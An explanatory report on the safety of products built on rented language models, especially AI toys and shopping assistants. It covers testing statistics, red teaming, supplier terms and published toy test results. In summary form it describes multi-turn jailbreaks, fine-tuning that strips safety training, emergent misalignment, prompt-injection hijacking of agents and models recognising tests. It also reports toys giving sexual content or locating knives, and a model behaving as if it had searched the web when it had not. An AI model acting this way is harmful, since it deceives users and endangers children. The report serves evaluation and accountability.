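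The limit is also an average over all customers, so it can hide a much higher failure rate in a small group. If one conversation in 100 involves a customer in distress, the sample contains about 30 of them. Thirty clean conversations rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. A million conversations a day would include 10,000 with customers in distress, and nearly 1,000 of those could go wrong without contradicting the test results.

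Test counts can also overstate how thoroughly a company has tested. Testing 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions is closer to running 30 tests than 3,000, because the answers to similar questions tend to fail together. If a tester finds a failure in conversation 2,000 and an engineer rewrites the system prompt to fix it, the count starts again, because the first 2,000 conversations tested an earlier version of the product.

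Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A tester who asks each question once learns only whether it failed that time. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability $p_i$ that question $i$ would produce a harmful reply, which testers can do by asking it many times. The chance of at least one failure when customers ask $n$ such questions once each is then

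$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

A few questions usually account for much of the risk. The researchers therefore used the ten riskiest questions in a small sample to estimate how risky the worst questions in a larger sample would be. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, and the method works only if the test questions resemble the ones real users ask, but it is still much better than assuming that zero failures in testing means zero risk.

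### Why attacks don't give a failure rate

The retailer can't use its red team's results in the same calculation, because red teamers choose attacks they expect to work. About 85% of the automated attacks on Meta's model succeeded, but that figure is almost no help in estimating what share of ordinary conversations with the model would go wrong.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates may not show which of two products is safer. The rate depends on which attacks the testers chose, how many tries they allowed and who judged the replies. For example, if an attack works 1% of the time, a team that counts each try separately could accurately report 1%, while a team that counts whether any of 50 tries succeeds could accurately report about 39% ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) for the same product.

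OpenAI's own data show that tests on difficult prompts can be a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined the kinds of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common in ChatGPT when a new model replaced an old one. OpenAI had tested each model on prompts that had caused trouble before. Those tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

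The researchers did much better by replaying real conversations. They took a random sample from the old model, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. This predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of content. It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and one fault turned out to be about 21 times more common than predicted. (The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.)

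One successful attack proves that the product can fail in that way, and gives engineers an example they can study and use to test their fix. For the gravest harms, one success is enough to justify a fix. If an attack gets the shopping assistant to tell a diabetic to stop taking insulin, the retailer should fix the problem without waiting to learn how often it happens. For a wrong delivery date, the rate matters more, so a representative sample of conversations is the better test.

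Red teaming proves much less when it finds no problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a failure to identify risks doesn't mean that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources. A company that reports only that it "red teamed" its chatbot therefore leaves out most of what readers need to judge the result, including the hours spent, the harms tested for and the testers' skills.

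### What short tests miss

Long conversations take a long time to test. A tester could try 50 separate attacks in the time it takes to hold one conversation of 50 messages, so people in a hurry will tend to send single messages. Park's students mostly did this, and the researchers added longer conversations to the system only afterwards, on advice from people in the industry. But some attacks need a long conversation, in which a tester begins with, for example, a harmless question about vitamins and relaxes one limit at a time. Microsoft's tool includes an automated attack of this kind, called Crescendo, so time is a bigger obstacle than knowledge.

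Adult testers can't easily imitate young children. They can open an account with a stated age of 13 and check whether the chatbot follows its age rule, but they don't naturally talk like small children, who mispronounce words and mix pretending with fact. A talking toy also has to turn speech into text, and transcription errors create questions that nobody would think to type. Experts also can't fully replace users in testing. Ren and colleagues describe a company that brought in psychologists to help build a therapy chatbot. The psychological questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or annoyed when an AI gave them.

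The evidence is mixed on whether safety training in English carries over to other languages. Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models had received safety training only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages are widely written, though. In another operation, the same team got a system to reveal its internal functions by using instructions in a language with little training text. An airline that flies to 40 countries shouldn't assume that its English tests cover all its passengers.

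The model may also detect a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, and mislabelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests. Exam-style questions were an obvious clue. Testers can reduce the problem by copying how customers write, including spelling mistakes and irrelevant details.

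A test from launch week can go out of date even if the supplier never replaces the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, perhaps because OpenAI changed the system prompt or people began using the model differently.

A deploying company could use the replay method when its supplier offers a new version of the model. It would replay last month's conversations, compare the old and new replies, and look closely at those that got worse. It needs a lawful basis for using the conversations, and it can't count on the supplier to do this work, since OpenAI's study left out API traffic. Before a first launch, the company has no conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues got rougher but still useful forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, though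 those conversations were with ChatGPT rather than with a shop's chatbot or a talking toy.

### Testing on early users

Supporters of staged release can argue that early users see far more replies than testers do. If 10,000 early users each receive ten replies a day for seven weeks, they will see 4.9 million replies, over 1,000 times as many as in the retailer's test. They will also ask things that no tester would think of. Snap said it learned about many of My AI's weaknesses from people who were trying to trick it, and a small team probably could not have invented all of their tricks.

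But a company learns from a bad reply only if somebody notices it. If customers report one bad reply in 50, an average of about 50 customers will receive one before the company hears of the fault. Snap reduced this problem by reviewing conversations itself. Even so, some faults became widely known only after the limited release had ended. In April 2023, just after Snap opened My AI to everyone, Fortune (2023) reported on screenshots in which the chatbot denied knowing a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's, and reproduced the behaviour. Subscribers had been using My AI for seven weeks by then. Some may have told Snap about the fault, but Snap evidently hadn't fixed it. Snap called My AI experimental and said it could occasionally give incorrect answers.

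Releasing a chatbot to real users is a reasonable way to discover strange tricks, but Snap didn't need to do that to see that the chatbot should have an age signal. It knew from the start that teenagers could use the chatbot and already had their birthdates, so it could have come up with this safeguard in a two-hour meeting instead of adding it after launch.

The case for testing with early users is therefore strongest when the company has already done the inexpensive tests and the likely failures are minor enough for customers to ignore. It also depends on who those users are. More than a third of My AI's daily UK users during the limited release were under 18, and an opening notice is weak evidence that a teenager agreed to take part in a trial. Adults who know they are testing something and can leave are in a much better position. Ren and colleagues describe one company that recruited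 especially aggressive users and placed them among its professional red teamers. The makers of the therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress, because they felt they owed this to people helping them.

The retailer could also set a limit on serious failures in advance. If it will tolerate one in 10,000 conversations, people or software must grade about 30,000 early conversations and find no serious failures before it can be 95% confident that the feature is within the limit. Without that grading, a staged release slows the launch but doesn't show whether the feature meets the limit.

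This approach is harder to use with products for small children. Adults can safely test a toy bear first, but they won't talk to it the way a four-year-old does. The toymaker could invite 30 children to play with the toy while their parents sit beside them, and record ten conversations with each child. If all 300 went well, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 1%, and probably higher, because ten conversations with the same child aren't independent. To get a much lower limit from tests with children, the toymaker would have to let thousands of them use a toy that it hasn't yet shown to be safe.

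## Whether the supplier's safeguards hold inside the product

A toymaker can't test a talking bear on thousands of small children, but the supplier of the bear's AI model has already tested that model far more heavily than any toymaker could. Many deploying companies rely on this testing, and it is valuable. However, the supplier tested the model without the name, personality and instructions that the toymaker gives the bear, and it may never have read those instructions.

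### What comes with the model

Suppliers train their models to refuse certain requests, and usually add filters and some monitoring. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* describes training its models to refuse requests that endanger minors and watching for abuse across all its services. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), the API includes filters, but the developer is responsible for choosing suitable safety settings. OpenAI gives developers moderation tools, and in March 2026 it also released written policies for them to use in prompts, covering risks to teenagers such as violent content and romantic roleplay. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) noted that OpenAI meant the policies as a starting point and did not include all of its internal safeguards in them.

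The customer also gets documentation and a usage policy. It normally doesn't get the training data, the supplier's full test results, a say in when the model changes, or a promise that the replies will be safe. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which sells the Grok models, warrants that its service will perform materially as its documentation describes. But SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the customer "solely responsible" for checking that a reply is accurate and suitable before relying on it or passing it on. Google gives an unusually frank warning that it has not tested its robot-control models with all makes of hardware. Similarly, no supplier can have tested its model in every consumer product that uses it, such as plush toys and shopping assistants.

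The supplier's rules can also hinder the customer's own testing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) without prior authorisation, and Google forbids attempts to bypass its filters. Red teaming involves doing these things. OpenAI does allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", and a retailer seems unlikely to lose its account for attacking its own shopping assistant, but a careful legal reviewer would want written permission before the red team starts.

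Companies' rules for users can make safeguards harder for outsiders to test. Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, told US senators that Meta's ban on overriding filters makes it impossible to assess whether the filters work for teenagers. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, forbids users to misrepresent their affiliation. Torney argued that this rule prevents testers from posing as teenagers.

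### How a product can weaken the safeguards

Safety training makes refusals more likely, but it doesn't add a separate check that works the same way regardless of the text around a request. The model bases its reply on all the text it receives, so a deploying company can change how often it refuses by changing the surrounding text. Training the model further can also change how often it refuses.

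Most companies change the model's personality first. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a range of personas through its system prompt, where a toymaker would describe its bear, and collected more than half a million replies. Depending on the persona, the replies were up to six times as toxic as usual. That model is long out of date and some of the personas were dictators, so the figure can't be applied to a cheerful bear in 2026. The variation between personas is more useful, because a supplier can't have measured the effect of a character that the toymaker invented last week. A system prompt can also make a model safer, as Snap hoped when it told My AI to answer teenagers suitably.

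Some companies also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. Researchers have known since 2023 that this can damage safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues largely undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, but to a lesser extent.

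In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

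No retailer would deliberately train its assistant on such material, but one might well fine-tune on five years of customer service chats, some written by staff who were rude, evasive or wrong about refunds. Reading the chats would not reveal what else the model had learned from them. The retailer would have to rerun its safety tests on the fine-tuned model, including tests on subjects that never came up in the chats.

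Long conversations are a problem even for a company that changes very little. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people attacking protected models over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time, against defences with reported single-digit failure rates for automated, single-message attacks. Because the longer attacks were also carried out by people instead of software, length may explain only part of the gap. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its November 2026 report, and the filters of two became less reliable as the conversation continued, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Any company can start a fresh conversation after 20 or 30 messages, though this is a crude remedy because the toy loses what was said earlier.

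Tools and documents let strangers put hidden instructions in front of the model, as in the email scam that Microsoft's red team described. In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* how often such attacks worked against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate on one set of tasks from 57% to 80%.

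Newer models probably resist those attacks better. The jump from 11% to 81% matters more than either figure, because a supplier's published score normally comes from known attacks. A retailer whose assistant reads reviews should assume that one will eventually contain an attack that works. The retailer can then prevent the assistant from issuing refunds or seeing other customers' addresses while it reads reviews.

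The supplier may also change the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same 100 sensitive questions to two OpenAI models in March and June 2023. The share answered directly fell from 21% to 5% for GPT-4 but rose from 2% to 8% for GPT-3.5. A company using GPT-3.5 would have had a less cautious product in June without changing its own code.

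Suppliers now commonly let developers choose a dated version of a model, which stays fixed until the supplier retires it. This prevents unannounced changes, but the company must move to a new version before the old one is retired. It can prepare by testing the two versions side by side, though the supplier sets the retirement date, which may fall in a busy period such as the weeks before Christmas.

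In nearly all these experiments, people were trying to break or alter a model. The results show that a supplier's safeguards can fail inside a product, and roughly what makes failure more likely, but not how often a supermarket's recipe bot, for example, will fail.

### PIRG signs up to make a toy

PIRG tested whether suppliers would notice that a developer was building a product for children. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich applied for developer access to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, and published the results on 2 March 2026 in *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.* They gave their company name as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

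Four of the five suppliers asked "no substantive vetting questions", in PIRG's words, while Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG then built a chatbot simulating a teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

The most damaging detail is the applicant's name, which contained the word "toy". A program that searched company names for that word would have caught the applicant without a questionnaire. Cross told Landymore that an AI company ought at least to have a list of everyone who had said they wanted to make a product for children.

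The 15-minute setup is weaker evidence against the suppliers than it sounds, because anyone can quickly write a system prompt for a bear and connect it to a model, and honest developers pay for an API partly for that speed. PIRG's simulated bears also never went on sale. The study didn't test whether a supplier that relies on monitoring would catch a bad product from its traffic some time after sign-up. PIRG could test this by running a simulated bear for a month, with conversations like a small child's, and recording whether the supplier got in touch. The study also didn't establish what Anthropic does with the answers to its questions.

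PIRG found signs of weak enforcement among toys already on sale. Google told PIRG that developers may not use its AI in products intended for minors, yet at least five toys claimed to use Gemini. FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1 after OpenAI suspended the toymaker's access. OpenAI replied that the access remained revoked. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have returned through another account. Parents can't tell which, and OpenAI did not explain further. PIRG's president argued in a letter to supporters that AI companies should not be able to outsource child safety to companies "we know nothing about" (Park, 2026).

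OpenAI used to know more about the applications built on its models. The changelog of its usage policies refers to an "App Review" process in March 2022. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring.

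Reviewing every application may well have become impractical as the number of developers grew, but a supplier can still review a few risky kinds, as OpenAI does. Since 20 November 2026 it has required prior approval for national security uses and for intermediaries that resell direct access to its models. An ordinary company that builds a model into its product needs no such approval. Amazon is stricter as a retailer. It told PIRG that brands selling AI toys in its store must be pre-approved and meet extra safety and privacy requirements, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). It is still unclear how Amazon will decide on approvals, as Fairplay complained.

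### Three suppliers' rules on children

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have chosen quite different rules for developers whose products reach minors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age rule for its own chatbot | 13 and over | 18 and over | Has a version for under-13s |
| Products for minors | Allowed | Allowed, with extra safeguards | Forbidden |
| Main demand on the developer | Keep sexual, violent and other unsuitable content from minors | Consider age checks, filters and monitoring, and disclose that users are talking to AI | Build nothing directed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
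| Stated means of enforcement | Monitoring and loss of access, with a right of appeal | Monitoring, periodic audits and suspension | Logs kept for a limited time to detect violations |

OpenAI's rules mostly prohibit outcomes, such as exposing minors to unsuitable content, promoting unhealthy diets to them, or involving them in sexual or violent roleplay. On a literal reading, a toymaker breaks these rules if its product gives a child a single bad reply, and it can learn of the breach only afterward. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement also barred customers from letting minors use the services without a parent's consent.

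Anthropic asks for precautions as well, which is more useful to a company still designing its product. Its usage policy requires companies to follow the guidelines for products serving minors, but in those guidelines Anthropic tells companies only that they "should" adopt safeguards. It threatens suspension if a company ignores a request to adopt them or if its violation rate stays high. Anthropic promises periodic audits and may provide a child-safety system prompt, which it admits is "not infallible".

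Google's ban is the clearest of the three and ought to be the easiest to enforce, because Google can see that a product is a toy without reading any conversations. The ban is also very broad. Teenagers book flights and look up recipes, so a strict reading of "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18" could cover most consumer chatbots. However, these terms don't govern direct use of Google's cloud platform. Some of the toys that PIRG found may use Gemini through that platform, and Snap's use of Gemini in a chatbot open to 13-year-olds doesn't necessarily break any rule.

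Google offers Gemini to children under 13 but forbids developers who use this API from doing the same, which seems odd. Google could reasonably answer that it fully controls its own product but not the products other developers build. That is a good reason both to have the ban and to check which developers are ignoring it.

### Why a small company may still be safer renting

PIRG gives too little weight to the safety benefits of using a large supplier's model. Without one, a three-person toymaker would probably download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, and add a list of forbidden words rather than hire a safety team. Nobody would then monitor the toy's conversations for abuse or be able to cut off the toymaker's access to the model, as OpenAI did to FoloToy. A large supplier also learns from attacks on all its customers, so a trick discovered in a banking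 chatbot may stop working in a toy.

The toymaker's own filter can add to the supplier's safeguards. If the supplier's training stops 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and the filter catches 80% of the bad replies that get through, only one request in 100 succeeds. This assumes the filter catches the replies the training missed about as easily as any others. If the toymaker rents the filter from the same supplier, the training and the filter may both miss the same requests when they are worded as a child would word them, and closer to five in 100 could succeed.

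The supplier can help only if it sees the conversations. SpaceXSI offers an option under which it deletes each conversation within an hour and keeps no logs, even for safety. A toymaker's privacy reviewer might sensibly choose that option for children's conversations, but the supplier could then no longer look back over a week and notice a pattern.

Tests of finished AI toys suggest that the model supplier's safeguards and the toymaker's own, even combined, still let through a lot of unsuitable content. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 27% of AI toy outputs in its tests were not appropriate for children, although every toy had guardrails on sensitive subjects. The testers were deliberately looking for problems, so this is not the rate in ordinary play. The figure also does not distinguish the supplier's failures from the toymaker's.

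Google's versions of Gemini for children are a cleaner test, because Google has the training data, the full test results and control over every update. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both the under-13 and the teenage versions "High Risk" and described them as adult products with some extra safety features. If Google couldn't satisfy an outside reviewer, a small toymaker with fewer advantages is unlikely to. A small company is therefore probably safer with a large supplier's safeguards than with only its own, as the defenders of renting argue. The rating is also a reason to doubt that anyone's safeguards are good enough yet for a product aimed at five-year-olds.

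### Outages, price and the bill for damage

A company that depends on a supplier for safety also depends on it to stay in business. If a supplier's service works 99.5% of the time, it is down for about 44 hours a year. A company with a second supplier, equally reliable and failing independently, would lose both at once for only about 13 minutes:

$$0.005 \times 0.005 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx 0.22 \text{ hours}.$$

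Using two suppliers also gives a company some bargaining power over price. Google can change its API prices 30 days after posting the new ones, and a customer with no alternative supplier has to pay them.

The backup model needs its own safety review, because it may behave quite differently with the same system prompt. Companies will be tempted to skip that review for a model they seldom use. If the backup fails ten times as often as the main model and handles 0.5% of conversations, it raises the overall failure rate by only about 4.5%, which would be easy to miss in a yearly average. During an outage, however, every customer gets the worse model. A children's toy could more safely play recorded songs until the main service returns.

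Losing access altogether is a bigger threat. SpaceXSI can end an agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. It can also suspend a customer for misuse, usually after giving it at least two business days to fix the problem. One person needs about four weeks to hold 3,000 test conversations, so a company with one tester would spend almost the whole notice period testing the replacement, before fixing anything. Testing a second model in advance gives the company time for a proper review and also protects it against an outage.

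Suppliers can also use the threat of a sudden cut-off to pressure customers to follow their rules, but that threat can make customers reluctant to report their own faults. A toymaker that finds its bear discussing sex has good reason to tell the supplier, which might be able to correct the model, but doing so could get it cut off. Suppliers could reduce this conflict by promising not to suspend a company just for reporting a fault, provided it reports promptly and takes the toy offline.

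If the feature harms somebody, the standard contracts leave much of the cost with the deploying company. SpaceXSI disclaims liability for its model's replies except where the agreement expressly provides otherwise, and makes the customer fully liable for what the customer's users do. OpenAI's business terms exclude indirect damages for both parties, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, an archive of company contracts. A retailer could therefore be unable to recover profits it lost in a scandal that began with a bad reply.

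OpenAI offers some customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims made against them, but it concerns intellectual property and would not cover an injury such as a child's burn. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* records that the indemnity doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also exclude a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. If a toymaker used this feature to give its bear a voice, and an actor with a similar voice made a claim, the toymaker would have to pay for its own defence.

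Large customers can negotiate better terms, but the companies with the fewest reviewers are the most likely to accept the standard terms with a click. Those terms leave them with most of the financial risk of a model they are the least able to check. However, a contract between two companies doesn't decide whom an injured family may sue.

### How responsibility gets lost between firms

Each company in the chain has a plausible reason to think another should do the checking. Anthropic tells developers that they are "best positioned" to address their products' risks. OpenAI has said that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. A toymaker can reply that it chose a reputable supplier because it couldn't assess a language model itself. Although all of this is true, a toy bear may go on sale without anyone having talked to it for an hour.

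Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer, because they worked on one module and somebody else would decide how to use it. Software engineers learn to work this way because nobody could build a shopping assistant if they first had to understand every component in it. This works well for a component with a precise specification, such as a program that adds sales tax, but badly for a language model, because no specification lists what the model will say to a child.

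Longer supply chains make this worse. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. SpaceXSI's terms allow a customer to build a service on Grok, that customer's users to build further services on it, and those services to have users of their own. SpaceXSI has no contract with any of the end users and relies on each customer to pass its rules along. A toy brand at the far end might know only the name of the firm that sold it a voice chatbot, and not know whom to ask if its toy's behaviour suddenly changed.

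OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries should help it learn a little more about who uses its models through them, although the rule covers only services that give others direct access to the models. Companies that build products on a model also need to hear about its faults from the supplier. SpaceXSI's terms require both sides to report suspected breaches of the usage rules promptly and to share relevant logs when reasonably asked. That duty concerns misuse by customers and their users, so if one toymaker discovers that the model handles a four-year-old's questions about medicine badly, the clause does not oblige SpaceXSI to warn other toymakers.

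## AI toys and the tests done after they went on sale

Most of what the public knows about the safety of AI toys comes from testers who bought the toys and talked to them. Many of the makers are small companies that publish little about their own tests, and some sell toys for children as young as three. Since November 2025, PIRG, NBC News and Common Sense Media have tested about 15 different toys between them. That is a tiny part of the market. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,500 AI toy companies operate in China alone. But NBC News chose popular toys, so the tests probably cover a larger share of the toys children own than of the toys on sale.

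### PIRG's four toys in 2025

Murray and colleagues wrote their report for PIRG, which has published a toy safety survey every year for four decades and added chatbot toys in 2025. They bought four of these toys for a total of $494. One, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test.

The researchers asked the other three toys where to find things like knives, matches and pills, and brought up adult topics. They tried this in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They also examined privacy, parental controls and how each toy kept a child playing. The toys often answered the same question differently on different occasions, so PIRG presents the replies only as a sample.

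| | Curio's Grok (a plush rocket) | Miko 3 (a small robot) | FoloToy's Kumma (a teddy bear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and stated ages | $99, ages 3 to 12 | $199, ages 5 to 10 | $99, no ages given |
| Age set for the test | 5 | 5 | No such setting |
| Model | Unclear, possibly OpenAI's | Unclear | OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another |
| Dangerous household objects | Refused most questions, but located plastic bags | Refused most, but located plastic bags and matches | Located knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
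| Adult subjects, short exchanges | Changed the subject | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Adult subjects, long conversations | Kept its limits | Remembered too little to have one | Became sexually explicit |

In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid adult subjects, but Kumma's safeguards failed as conversations went on. Once a researcher had introduced a sexual topic, the bear discussed it in detail and raised further topics that nobody had mentioned. PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and its results can't show how often a real child would hear such answers. But children repeat words they overhear, and one topic was enough to prompt these responses from Kumma.

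FoloToy could have found this fault itself. OpenAI publicly warned in August 2025 that during a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", as Murray and colleagues note. An employee who had read the warning and talked to the bear for an hour would have had a good chance of finding the problem, because PIRG's researchers found it with a retail toy and no inside knowledge.

Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy Grok and FoloToy's Kumma may have used models from the same supplier. If they did, the difference between the toys came largely from what each toymaker had added. Curio told parents in its app that its toys don't discuss adult themes, violence or politics, while FoloToy did not claim on its website to have strong safeguards. Curio's limits could still fail. When a friend of a New York Times reporter pressed another Curio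 toy harder, it said where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns.

Miko 3 had a cruder protection: it didn't retain earlier exchanges, except in one mode that could retain a few. When a researcher told the robot his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, it couldn't answer. This lack of memory prevents users from leading a toy gradually towards a forbidden subject, but it also makes the toy less enjoyable to talk to, so a maker has a commercial reason to add memory and weaken the protection.

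Some of the faults would not have shown up with typed questions. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game. The robot also rewarded daily play with "gems". When a researcher asked to leave, it once displayed a scared face and shook its body. A content filter would not catch any of this, because the words were mostly harmless.

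### What FoloToy's audit could have covered

Murray and colleagues published on 13 November 2025. Within days, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy had taken all its toys off sale for a safety audit. The suspension didn't necessarily disable Kumma, because owners could choose other models through FoloToy's web interface. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running on a model from Mistral, a French company. A supplier that cuts off a toymaker can withdraw only its own model, and FoloToy's auditors would have had to test every model that an owner could select.

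FoloToy's pause seems to have lasted only weeks. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* describes tests of five toys sold for the 2025 holidays, including FoloToy's Sunflower Warmie. NBC News may have bought the toy before the pause, but described it as available online.

Suppose that FoloToy had three testers, each working 40 hours a week, and that each test conversation lasted an hour, like the longest of PIRG's. In one week they could hold 120 conversations. If none of them went wrong, FoloToy could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about

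$$\frac{3}{120} = 2.5\%.$$

Four weeks would bring the limit down to about 0.6%. Those figures are for one toy running on one model, with no time for repairs. With two toys and two models, the same week would allow only 30 conversations for each combination, and the limit would be about 10%. Software could hold many more conversations, but unless it used the toy's microphone it would miss mistakes like the one Miko 3 made with its own name.

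In a few weeks, FoloToy could repeat PIRG's questions, block the subjects that caused trouble, end long conversations early, and stop owners from choosing untested models. It could then reasonably say that it had fixed the problem PIRG found, but not that it had measured how often Kumma would fail in other ways.

Kumma went back on sale, and PIRG tested it again for its 2026 report. This time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice. That is good evidence that FoloToy fixed the fault. The audit may not fully explain the improvement, since FoloToy had a year to change the bear's model and filters.

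### The tests of 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published in November. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reported that PIRG bought six of them on Amazon. Two toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers after long conversations. The panda, a $120 stuffed animal, also listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children aged three and up, has a chatbot that costs $4.99 a month. It told researchers where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags.

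PIRG had already gotten sexually explicit answers from Alilo's bunny in a second round of tests in 2025. That December, Alilo told NBC News it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review and verification process", but a year later PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". FoloToy had also announced a review after PIRG's findings, and its toy passed the next test. Parents could not have predicted the different results from the two announcements, which sounded equally thorough. Daily Voice's report did not include a reply from GoLabs.

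Other faults in 2026 were simpler. Ropet's robotic pet took photographs of a researcher while in Minor Mode, a setting that Ropet says prevents this. This was an ordinary software fault, and someone at Ropet with no knowledge of language models could have tested for it by switching the setting on and checking whether the camera still worked.

NBC News also tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys that month. A plush cat, Contixo's Pixie-Paw, described historical atrocities in graphic detail when asked. Smile's Leizi companion kept switching from English to Mandarin, and Fitkol's B.B. Hue rabbit, sold as an educational toy, misspelled "apple". Smile told NBC News that it had voluntarily withdrawn some toys because of "inconsistent conversational responses and unintended language switching". Contixo and Fitkol didn't answer repeated emails. Hardly any of these faults required skilled red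 teaming to find.

The BBC found that an AI teddy for three-year-olds, tested in Britain, gave a reply about self-harm without prompting, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*. Toymakers can object that adult testers were trying to get harmful replies in most of these cases, but this incident shows that such replies don't always need an adult to provoke them. A single incident doesn't establish how often they occur.

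### Did the toys get safer?

In PIRG's 2025 report, one of the three toys that worked became sexually explicit. In 2026, two of seven did. These shares are similar, but the samples are too small to rule out a large improvement or a large decline. If PIRG had chosen its toys at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all AI toys with this fault would be about 1% to 91% in the first year and 4% to 71% in the second. However, PIRG didn't choose at random, and by 2026 its researchers had another year of practice at finding weaknesses.

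Kumma improved from one year to the next, but Alilo's bunny did not. Miko 3, which had already refused most bad requests, became less likely to protest when a researcher ended the conversation, and parents could switch its chatbot off entirely, as Giella reported. Curio's Grok still listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on. Public criticism evidently helps with some makers, but Alilo's bunny stayed on sale for most of a year with a serious fault that PIRG had publicly described.

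### The makers that did well, and what children gain

Miko has the strongest case among toymakers that it designed its toy carefully. It told Newsweek that PIRG's 2026 report had named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. It also cited a certification under American children's privacy law and said its robot beats leading general-purpose models in its own child-safety benchmarks. Miko did not include the scores, which weakens the last claim, because models built for adults are a low standard for a five-year-old's toy. Still, Miko claims to have measured its robot's safety, which few toymakers do.

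Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) was much harsher on the same robot. It examined Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". PIRG's praise, as Miko reports it, concerns guardrails, while Common Sense Media also objects to features that encourage emotional attachment and to the amount of data that toys collect. The two groups don't necessarily disagree about how Miko 3 behaves, since a toy could refuse every bad request and still have both of these problems.

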